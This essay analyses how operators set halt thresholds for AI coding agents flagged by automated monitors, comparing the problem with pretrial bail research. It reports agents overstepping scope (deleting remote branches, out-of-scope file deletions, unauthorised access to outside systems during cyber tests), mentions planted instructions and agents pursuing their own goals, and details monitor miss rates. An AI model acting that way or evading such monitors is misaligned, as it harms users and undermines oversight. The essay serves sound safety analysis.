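# Setting halt thresholds for AI agents flagged by automated monitors: what bail research teaches

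## The decision after a flag, and its likeness to bail

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and sends requests to other systems, often for hours and with nobody watching each step. Companies that deploy agents therefore often use a monitor, a second automated system that is usually another AI model, to score how dangerous the agent's actions are. The monitor raises a flag when an action or a session looks dangerous, and a person or a fixed rule then decides whether the agent carries on. The halt threshold is the probability of serious harm above which that person or rule stops the agent. Judges face a similar choice when they decide which accused people wait for trial in jail, and economists and lawyers have spent years measuring how those decisions go wrong.

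Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a small case. A user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on the same code. Local branches sit on the user's own machine, and remote ones sit on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode, in which a monitor approves or refuses actions in place of the user, would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

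Or the user may have meant all of them, in which case the block wastes only a little time. The monitor has to block or allow the command before it runs, while the user's intent is still uncertain.

The user sets the task, the agent carries it out, the monitor scores the agent's actions, and a reviewer decides what to do about a flag. In auto mode, the monitor's verdict takes effect at once, without a reviewer. At first, a flag blocks only that action. The agent receives the refusal, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, and goes on working. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to review. If the agent is running in the background with no user to ask, the system terminates the process.

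Other operators might cut off some of the agent's access or move it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can act without affecting real systems. A halt is any measure that stops the task from continuing as before, whether a pause, a move to a sandbox or a shutdown. Refusing a single command counts only as a restriction. Anthropic observes that long tasks would suffer badly if every false alarm ended the session, but that a false alarm is tolerable if it requires only one retry.

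Some flags concern much worse harms than lost branches. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 some seven hundred OpenAI agents under test compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. The right halt threshold for that kind of harm may differ from the one for lost branches, so a threshold is meaningless until the operator specifies which harm it guards against.

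### The four outcomes

A dangerous agent is one that would cause the defined harm if left to continue, whatever its motive. Every other agent is safe. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager to help, it misjudges how far the damage will reach, it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own. The defence in all four cases is to block the action.

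Halting a flagged agent is a rightful halt if the agent is dangerous and a wrongful halt if it is safe. Letting the agent continue is a rightful release if it is safe and a missed danger if it is not. Perez illustrates the two errors, wrongful halts and missed dangers, with the stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason can also do harm, because the sudden stop can injure people on the steps.

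The counts below are invented, for a monitor that watches 1,000 agent sessions and whose every flag leads to a halt.

| | Flagged and halted | Not flagged, continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 (rightful halts) | 4 (missed dangers) | 20 |
| Safe | 49 (wrongful halts) | 931 (rightful releases) | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are dangerous (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of dangerous sessions that the monitor flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of safe sessions that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are dangerous (16 of 65, or about 25%).

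A reviewer looking at a flagged session needs to know the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision can be low even when the false-positive rate is low. If safe sessions outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, three out of four halts are wrongful for a monitor that wrongly flags one safe session in twenty. Developers may publish only the false-positive rate and recall, the share of dangerous sessions the monitor flags. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. Its monitor missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, so its recall was about 83%, though the sample is small. Calculating precision would also require the base rate, which is how common overeager actions are.

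The same test shows the effect of moving the threshold. Auto mode's monitor works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". On its own, it blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of the overeager ones. Whatever it flags goes to a second stage, which receives the same material but with a closing instruction to reason carefully. With both stages running, wrongful blocks fall to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. The extra reasoning presumably accounts for some of the drop in wrongful blocks, but the second stage can only clear what the first one flagged, so adding it could only increase misses. The published design gives no probability of harm at which the monitor should block, so the wording of the instructions in effect sets the threshold.

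The table gets more complicated when a reviewer decides whether to halt a flagged agent. If the monitor flags a dangerous agent and the reviewer releases it, the error is the reviewer's and does not lower the monitor's recall. The reviewer may also release a safe agent that the monitor wrongly flagged. A human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation is called an override.

### What a judge decides before trial

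After an arrest in the United States, the accused person may wait months for a trial, at home or in jail. Pretrial detention means jailing them until the trial because a judge predicts they would flee or commit a crime if released. The judge does not decide whether they committed the offence they are charged with, which is a matter for the trial.

For a long time, the only official purpose of bail was to make sure defendants came back to court. Courts took a deposit and returned it when the defendant appeared. *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) describes how protecting the public openly became a second purpose. Judges had long kept defendants they thought dangerous in jail by setting bail higher than those defendants could pay. Between 1968 and 1984, thirty-four states amended their statutes to allow detention or restrictive conditions for defendants considered dangerous, and Congress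 did the same for the federal courts in the Bail Reform Act of 1984.

The leading decision on that Act is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and offered wiretap evidence and witnesses who would tie him to two murder conspiracies. The trial court ordered him held. An appeals court struck down the provision, reasoning that the government may not lock people up simply to prevent future crimes. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three.

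The majority classed this detention as regulation, not punishment. Congress aimed to prevent danger, and the measure was not excessive for that aim because it covered only serious charges, came with a prompt hearing and had a time limit. The majority then held that the government's interest in safety can outweigh a person's interest in liberty. It relied heavily on the Act's safeguards: the accused may have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses, the judge must give written reasons, and the government must prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence". The Court called detention before trial a "carefully limited exception".

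Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that treating prevention as regulation would justify far too much. If Congress found that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime, much of it at night, he wrote, the majority's reasoning would make a dusk-to-dawn curfew for the unemployed mere regulation. Few people would raise that objection on behalf of a coding agent. The decision also names no probability of harm that would justify detention, and this weakness applies to agents almost unchanged.

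The "clear and convincing" standard sets how sure a judge must be that a defendant poses a danger no release conditions can control, but not how large that danger must be. A judge could be convinced that a defendant has a one in ten chance of committing a violent crime and still not know from the decision whether that is enough to detain them. Mayson calls the standards "extremely vague" and considers this one reason the limits have had so little effect. Before 1984, about 24% of federal defendants stayed in jail until trial, and by 2010 at least 64% did. Other things changed over those years, so vagueness can hardly explain the whole rise.

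Statistical risk tools have made the missing number harder to ignore. The usual tool is a checklist. Its developers identify traits that went along with rearrest or missed court dates in past cases and give each trait points, which add up to a person's risk score. Someone must then choose the score at which a person counts as high risk. People given that label may still be unlikely to be rearrested. According to Mayson, people in the top bracket of the federal tool had a projected 10% chance of rearrest for any crime before trial. In Florida the figure for the high-risk group was 16% over six months. The Public Safety Assessment was then the most widely used tool in state systems, and about 8% of the people it marked as high risk for violence were arrested on a new violent charge within six months.

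Percentages like these imply a number of detentions for each crime prevented. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson give the example of people who each have a 20% chance of committing an assault if they aren't jailed. Detaining five of them prevents one assault on average. At 8%, it would take twelve or thirteen detentions. The law requires the gain in safety to outweigh the loss of liberty, but it is unsettled whether detaining five people, or thirteen, to prevent one assault meets that requirement.

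### The two decisions side by side

The judge and the operator both act on a forecast of harm, and the defendant or agent might have done none if released or left running. The two decisions correspond roughly as follows.

| Bail | AI agents | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| An arrest brings a person before a judge | A flag brings an action or session up for decision | The monitor marks a command as dangerous |
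| Risk score, with cut points | Monitor score, with a halt threshold | A yes-or-no verdict, with no stated probability |
| Release on conditions, such as GPS monitoring | Restrictions on what the agent may do | A refused command, after which the agent tries another way |
| Jail | Pause, sandbox or shutdown | A stop after three refusals in a row or twenty in all |
| Hearing and appeal | Review of the flag | The user decides; with no user present, the process ends |

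The first row needs care because an arrest can seem like more than evidence. Mayson argues that it should not count as more when the aim is to prevent future crime. She imagines a state that runs its risk tool on everyone who visits the Department of Motor Vehicles and jails those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would find that intolerable, and she finds no clear reason why the same 16% should be enough to jail someone who faces a charge. The argument is easier to accept for agents than for defendants. A flag matters because of the probability of harm it supports. If the operator learns from another source that an unflagged agent is just as likely to do the same damage, the case for halting it is just as strong.

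The parallel in the last row is incomplete because Salerno could testify and have his lawyer challenge the government's evidence, while auto mode's monitor never sees the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision.

Lawyers have already made a similar comparison. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) liken the reversible suspension of an AI system to pretrial detention, quarantine and involuntary commitment. They sketch a procedure in which a trusted monitor detects signs of risk and temporarily suspends the system, and a board of humans and AIs then decides whether to restore it. They argue from legal doctrine and write about hypothetical future AI systems with legal personhood, a status they do not propose for current systems. Perez asks who may stop current agents and on what evidence, but he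 takes his comparisons from escalators, process plants and railways. He also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again.

No AI developer appears to have based its halt rule on bail research. The comparison is imperfect, since a paused agent does not lose a month of its life, as a jailed defendant can. It is useful for analysis because American police make around eleven million arrests a year, and the decisions that follow leave court and arrest records that researchers can use to look for errors in those decisions.

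## Estimating how many flagged agents are dangerous

A halt threshold is a probability, so an operator applying it needs to estimate how likely a flagged agent is to cause harm. The operator first has to define the harm, the period in which it could happen, and the unit to count, such as an action, a session or an agent. Changing any one of these can change the estimate tenfold.

In bail research, the rearrest rate among people rated high risk varies widely with the type of offence counted and the length of follow-up. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) tracked rearrests among people released from jail before trial. COMPAS is a widely used tool that rates people as low, medium or high risk. Of the 578 people rated high risk for violence, 2.5% were arrested for a new violent offence within one month. Among those who could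 be followed for twelve months, the figure was 12.5%. COMPAS also scores the risk of reoffending of any kind, and in the high-risk group on that score, 13.2% were rearrested within one month and 61% within twelve. All these figures count arrests, which may not measure crime well.

At 2.5%, as Stevenson and Mayson point out, a court would have to jail forty people for a month each to avert one violent offence. The twelve-month figure implies only eight people per offence, but they would have to stay in jail for the whole year, which makes 96 months of jail per offence instead of 40. The period in the estimate has to match the length of the detention, so an operator would be wrong to justify pausing an agent for an hour by the chance that it does some damage this year.

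Error rates also depend on whether an operator counts all actions or only those the monitor reviews. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a feature called Auto-review uses a second agent to approve or refuse actions that Codex wants to take outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and refused 7, which is about 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions. An operator can use either count, but taking the false-positive rate from one and the base rate from the other can make the precision estimate wrong by a factor of about fourteen. Anthropic's auto mode raises the same problem, because file reads and edits inside the project folder never reach its monitor.

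### From error rates to precision

Once the units agree, precision follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both dangerous and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are safe but flagged.

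Anthropic's March 2026 test of auto mode supplies two of the three inputs. With both stages of the monitor running, the false-positive rate was 0.4% and recall on real overeager actions was about 83%. With only the first stage, they were 8.5% and about 93%. The company also tested the monitor on 1,000 synthetic examples of data theft, many disguised. Adding the second stage raised the share it missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

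The third input, the base rate, is missing, so the best option is to try several values. These figures use the results for real overeager actions.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Precision, first stage alone | Precision, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The middle row is easy to check by counting. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the full monitor flags 83 of them. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,900 safe ones, or about 400. So 83 of roughly 483 flags are correct.

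A flag multiplies the odds of danger by the monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate. For auto mode, that is 83% ÷ 0.4%, or about 200. This is strong evidence, but 49 in 50 flags are still wrong when the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

The COMPAS high-risk label is far weaker evidence than the monitor's flag. Blomberg and colleagues' one-month figures imply that police rearrested roughly 57 of 5,575 people for violence, or about 1%. Among people labeled high-risk, the rate was 2.5%, so the label multiplied the odds by about two and a half. Nearly half of the 57 had been in the low-risk group. The comparison somewhat favors the monitor, because judging a command that is about to run is easier than predicting what a person will do over the next month.

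The monitor missed nine of the 52 overeager actions in the test, a rate of 17%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that uncertainty has little effect on precision, which stays between 15% and 19%, but about three times as many dangerous actions would get through at the high end as at the low end. The test may also understate the miss rate, because Anthropic drew the sample from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, which excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

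### How errors add up over a session

A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action can still flag a large share of safe sessions, because agents take many actions. If errors are independent, the chance that a safe session gets at least one flag is 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ, where n is the number of actions the monitor judges. That chance is about 33% for 100 actions and about 87% for 500.

Suppose that every session has 100 actions and that one session in 1,000 contains a single dangerous action. The monitor would flag about 89% of the dangerous sessions at least once, slightly more than its recall per action, because a false alarm on one of the session's safe actions also counts. It would also flag 33% of the safe sessions. Only about 0.3% of flagged sessions would be dangerous, so an operator who halted every session at its first flag would stop about 370 safe sessions for each dangerous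 one. Given these rates, auto mode's practice of refusing the flagged action and letting the agent continue makes a lot of sense.

The formula's assumption that false alarms are independent is doubtful. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode from outside the company. When the monitor blocked a legitimate command to restart several services, the agent often tried to restart them one at a time and was wrongly blocked again, all because of the same misjudgment. If false alarms cluster like this, they affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, with more false alarms in each affected session.

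Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a figure that allows a rough check. The payroll company Gusto reported that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May contained a refusal. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, mistakes alone would produce that 10% if each session had 26 monitored actions. Mistakes may explain less of it if Gusto's sessions are shorter, its errors cluster, or its false-positive rate is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic takes the figure as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure alone can't support that because it counts both correct and mistaken refusals.

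### Why error rates shift with the cases

The calculations so far use error rates from Anthropic's own traffic. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that this is risky. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests covering four tasks: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting branches. Each request had a clear goal, but many left the exact targets vague, and the targets the agent was allowed to act on sat next to similar ones that were off limits. A fixed rule determined which targets were allowed. Another AI model applied the rule to each of the 253 actions that changed something, and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

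| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (outside the allowed targets) | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Safe | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Of the 49 actions it blocked, 27 were dangerous, a precision of 55%. That is much higher than the 17% calculated above for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but 56% of all the actions in this test were dangerous, so a blocked action was about as likely to be dangerous as any other. Precision on a benchmark with so many dangerous cases is close to useless for predicting precision in ordinary work.

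The average also combines tasks with very different shares of dangerous actions. In the restart tasks, only 4 of the 44 actions were dangerous, and 13 of the monitor's 14 blocks were wrong. In the file-deletion tasks, 84 of 88 actions were dangerous, and 6 of the monitor's 7 blocks were right.

Part of the miss rate comes from edits to files inside the project, which auto mode never checks. Agents made 93 of the changes this way, and 51 of those were dangerous. Even among the 160 actions it judged, the monitor missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

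Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic measured accidental overreach in everyday work, while their own study was a stress test designed around unclear permission. That seems right, but an operator still has to work out which test its own users' requests resemble.

The problem persisted with newer models. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the 128 requests on later versions of three products. Claude Code's monitor missed 54% of out-of-scope actions and had a false-positive rate of 37%. The corresponding figures were 93% and 10% for Codex's monitor, and 80% and 31% for the monitor in Qwen Code, a third coding agent. The samples were small, and the verdicts were unstable. On three passes over the same 24 dangerous actions, Claude Code's monitor missed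 13, then 10, then 16.

Yang and colleagues also found why the error rates were so high. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The researchers then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and had the monitors judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false-positive rates fell to 2–3%. When the agents received the sentence at the start of a task, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns.

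Telling the monitor and the agent exactly what was off limits reduced the error rates and brought the base rate on these tasks to zero. Real operators should expect smaller improvements, because the added sentences came from the answer key and so left nothing out.

An operator should also distrust any miss rate reported without a false-positive rate. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's monitor with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses dropped from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model had refused to give a verdict on any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 safe actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

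Most published recall figures come from artificial test cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, and explain that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rarer dangerous situations to test on. Anthropic's newer figure of 89% comes from dangerous commands that researchers planted in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. These tests are a reasonable way to compare monitors, but their recall figures are a stopgap in the precision formula until the operator has its own labelled cases.

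### What companies know about base rates

There is little public data on base rates, and nearly all of it comes from the developers. OpenAI uses a separate monitor to review each session of its internal coding agents within half an hour of the session's end. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives the company's counts for the first five months. Over tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real session triggered the highest severity level.

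If "tens of millions" means twenty million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. This is the rate of alerts. To estimate the base rate of dangerous sessions, we would have to remove the staff tests and false alarms, which would lower the figure, and add the dangerous sessions that the monitor missed, which would raise it. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet measure the missed share with confidence on real traffic. Encouragingly, the monitor caught every case that employees reported independently, though employees can only report what they notice.

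The closest thing to a direct measurement of precision comes from Anthropic, which had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review. The scale ran from 0 to 10, and a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. If a session counts as seriously harmful when it contains harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, then 2.4% of the flagged sessions run in auto mode were seriously harmful, as were 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand.

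These percentages may not transfer well. The pipeline is a different system from auto mode's monitor, the grader was a model, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Auto mode had also blocked some dangerous actions before they could do harm. Still, the figures are about the size Bayes' rule predicts for a rare harm and a decent monitor.

Very severe harms are rarer still, and their base rate depends heavily on which sessions go into the denominator. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents, spread over seven test runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The first stage of that search selected 9.2 million transcripts for further review, but it looked for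 signs of internet access, so this figure is not a count of alarms about danger.

Most of the 481 million runs probably offered little opportunity for a break-in. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs. That is about one in 23,500, roughly 3,000 times the rate across all 481 million. An operator assessing a flagged agent that has internet access and an instruction to attack something should start from the one-in-23,500 rate.

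### An illustrative operator

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day. A session counts as dangerous if, during the rest of it, the agent would destroy live data that the user did not ask it to touch. Ten sessions a day are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 80% of the dangerous sessions (its recall) and 2% of the others (its false-positive rate).

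| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

The company gets about 208 flags a day, and 8 of them are correct, so precision is 3.8%. A flag raises the probability of danger from one in 1,000 to one in 26. Whether one in 26 is enough to justify a halt depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

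Catching all ten dangerous sessions would raise precision to only 4.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 29%, as would a tenfold increase in the number of dangerous sessions. If only one session a day were dangerous, precision would fall to 0.4%. A company that wants a larger share of its flags to be correct should therefore work on false alarms first, although it still needs better recall to reduce the two misses a day.

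The company might hope to work backwards from its flags to the base rate. Rearranging the arithmetic gives

base rate = (share of sessions flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With 2.08% of sessions flagged and the correct error rates, this formula returns the true rate of 0.1%. But if the company believes its false-positive rate is 1.9% when it is really 2%, the formula gives 0.23%, or 23 dangerous sessions a day instead of 10. If it believes the rate is 2.1%, the estimate is negative. Because false alarms outnumber dangerous sessions twenty to one, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate by more than the true number of dangerous sessions.

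Counting flags isn't enough, so somebody has to read sessions. Reading all 208 flagged sessions each day would show which 8 were dangerous, provided the reader can tell whether a session was dangerous even if the company cut it short. Finding the dangerous sessions that the monitor missed takes far more work. Only one unflagged session in about 4,900 is dangerous, so a reviewer who samples them at random would read thousands of harmless logs for each dangerous one found.

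## Pricing a wrongful halt against a missed danger

If the company with 208 flags a day halts every flagged agent, it stops 25 safe agents for each dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrongful halt does and how much a missed danger does. The company can compare these harms only if it measures them in the same unit.

Courts have a harder version of this problem, because they must compare one person's freedom with another person's safety. Economists often put a price on a harm by asking people how much they would pay to avoid it. Stevenson and Mayson object that the answer depends on how much money a person has. They instead asked people to compare jail with crime directly, a method they call relative harm valuation.

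### Comparing jail with crime

Stevenson describes the survey in UVA Law's podcast episode *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between the two, for example between a month in jail and a burglary. Anyone who chose the month chose again with a longer stay, such as a year. After a few of these choices, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime, which was burglary, robbery or serious assault.

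The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. In every question, respondents imagined both harms happening to themselves. Stevenson expected that people asked about a stranger in jail would have assumed he had done something bad and cared less about his suffering.

Stevenson and Mayson turn these answers into a rule by drawing two principles from existing law. Detention must prevent more harm than it inflicts, and the harm to the detained person counts in full, because the law forbids punishment before conviction. They argue that the Supreme Court adopted this cost-benefit approach in *Salerno*, and they work out what it would require without endorsing it.

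To break even by the median answer, a month in jail would have to prevent one serious assault, ten robberies or thirty burglaries. The Appeal's essay *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* describes hypothetical people with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks. Jailing two of them for those two weeks would prevent one assault on average and take one month of jail in total, which roughly breaks even. Among people whom COMPAS rated high risk for violence, preventing one violent offence takes forty months of jail, so by the same answer detention does about forty times as much harm as it prevents.

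Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to jail, and that people should rarely be detained for dangerousness. American jails hold almost half a million people awaiting trial on any given day.

The figure of forty is rough. Police don't make an arrest for every violent crime. If they made one for every four, jail would still do ten times as much harm as it prevents. On the other hand, some of the arrests were presumably for violence less serious than an aggravated assault. The figures for robberies and burglaries also assume that every day in jail is as bad as the first.

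### Objections to the survey

People may be poor judges of experiences they have never had. Stevenson and Mayson reply that nearly a third of their respondents reported that they or a loved one had been in jail, and another third that they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. The medians in both groups were almost identical to the overall medians. That is reassuring, although having a loved one in jail gives a person less direct knowledge of it than being jailed.

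Two other legal scholars, Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, independently arrived at the same method for judging prison sentences, but their results were less uniform. As all four scholars report in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, a kind of difference that a median can hide.

The survey also leaves out harm to anyone except the victim and the detained person. Crime frightens neighbours, and jail separates parents from children and costs taxpayers money. Stevenson and Mayson argue that indirect harms arise on both sides and would not change the main result. They don't measure these harms, but the size of the gap supports their claim. With a ratio of forty, a crime would have to harm other people 39 times as much as it harms the victim before detention prevented as much harm as it caused, even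 assuming that jail harms only the detainee.

The hardest objection is that an arrested person may deserve less concern than an innocent victim. Stevenson and Mayson reply that this is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. But they admit that the intuition is strong, and that it can seem unjust to weigh an arrested person equally with someone he has credibly been accused of threatening. They leave the conflict unresolved. Still, justifying jail for the whole COMPAS high-risk group would take an extreme discount, with a month of a detainee's life counting for one fortieth of a month of anyone else's.

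This objection is weaker for AI agents because the user bears most of the losses from a halt, whether or not the halt can also harm the agent. Unless the user asked the agent to do harm, the operator has no reason to discount those losses.

### What jail costs after release

The survey compares a crime with time in jail, but detention also has effects that last for years. These are difficult to measure because judges tend to jail the people they consider riskier, who might have done worse even if released.

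Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, separated the effect of detention from the effect of being a riskier person by comparing defendants who came before strict and lenient bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami. Courts there assign bail judges in a way that is close to random, and some judges are much stricter than others. One defendant can therefore be jailed while a similar one goes home because different judges heard their cases. The data covered more than 400,000 defendants, whom the economists linked to tax records.

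*Proposals for Improving the U.S. Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2019) reports that detention for as little as three days raised the chance of conviction by 14.0 percentage points. Most of the increase came from guilty pleas, which rose by 10.8 points. A person held on a minor charge can often go home at once by pleading guilty and accepting time served as the sentence, while holding out for a trial can mean more time in jail. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detention had lowered the chance of having a job in the formal economy by 9.4 points, or about a quarter.

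Detention also reduced the chance of rearrest before the case ended by 18.9 points, since people in jail have little opportunity to commit crimes outside it. But it raised the chance of rearrest in the two years after the case ended by 12.1 points, and the economists detected no net effect on crime over the whole period. A court that counted only rearrests before the case ended would therefore overestimate how much crime detention prevents.

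The economists added up the costs of jail, finding people who miss court, crime and lost income, and put the net cost of detention at between $55,143 and $99,124 per person. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, advise caution about this estimate. It omits the loss of freedom and the effect on relatives who need care, which would raise it, and any deterrent effect on people the police never arrested, which would lower it. It also applies only to defendants about whom judges disagree. They made up about 13% of the sample and were more likely than others to face minor or nonviolent charges, so the estimate is of little use for people whom every judge would detain.

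For an operator, the lesson is that the cost of a halt may go well beyond the hours the agent stands still.

The harm done by a halt also varies from case to case. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, warns that risk tools recommend jailing high-risk defendants without accounting for the possibility that jail may also harm these defendants most. Agents probably present a similar problem. An agent moving a live database can do more damage than one editing a draft, but stopping it halfway also does more harm.

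### What a wrongful halt costs

The most obvious harm from a wrongful halt is lost or half-finished work. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can leave things worse than if it had never started. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, the records are split between two places, and somebody has to finish the move or undo it.

Waiting for someone to lift a wrongful halt can waste more time than checking the flag. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight so that finished work is ready for review by morning. A wrongful halt at one o'clock could waste the whole night if nobody is awake to lift it, even if the check takes two minutes. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This gives a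 rough idea of how much work frequent interruptions prevent, but the people who adopt auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

A refusal delays the work much less when the agent can find another way to proceed. Of the seven refused actions in the OpenAI snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues describe, Codex found a safer alternative to four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. If a refusal was mistaken, it delayed the work by perhaps a minute when Codex found an alternative, and for as long as the user was away when it stopped to ask.

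Reviewers' time is easier to estimate. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the invented company's 208 daily flags would take more than 17 hours, with all but about 40 minutes spent on false alarms.

Wrongful halts may do the most harm when users get tired of interruptions and switch the safeguard off. In Anthropic's August 2026 data, 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code began with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent gives the computer. About half of those who used the command-line version had written their own rules to let certain commands through. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly everything.

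Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had the same Python rule. They list this rule and switching to a mode with no restrictions among the dangers of frustrating people with approval requests.

These users were avoiding requests for approval, which are far more frequent than halts. In the OpenAI snapshot, asking the user about every action outside the sandbox would have caused 720 interruptions, while automated review caused three. The figures show that people will abandon a safeguard that annoys them, but not how many wrongful halts would lead them to do so. Some of the bypassed sessions may also have run in disposable environments, where there was little to protect.

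Even so, the loss could be large. The invented company's monitor flags eight of the ten dangerous sessions each day. If users switched it off in a quarter of all sessions, and those sessions were as dangerous as the rest, it would flag only six, and missed dangers would double from two to four. Making the monitor more sensitive could also backfire. If it caught 90% of the dangerous sessions it saw, but the extra false alarms led users to switch it off in a quarter of all sessions, it would catch 67.5% of all dangerous sessions, down from 80%. Detention in Philadelphia and Miami had a similar pattern, with less crime at first and more later.

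### What a missed danger costs

The weight of a missed danger depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and how much of it a halt would still prevent when the flag arrives.

A starting point for rating severity is the scale from Anthropic's review of flagged sessions, which runs from 0 for something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. The model that graded the sessions also recorded how explicitly the user had asked for each action, which let Anthropic separate harm the user requested from harm the agent caused with less direction. An operator should make the same distinction, because a deletion the user clearly ordered is not a missed danger in the same sense as one the agent made with less direction.

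Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged, serious harm that the user had not requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%), and the gap held at every severity level the company tested. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The pipeline may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower the percentage without reducing harm.

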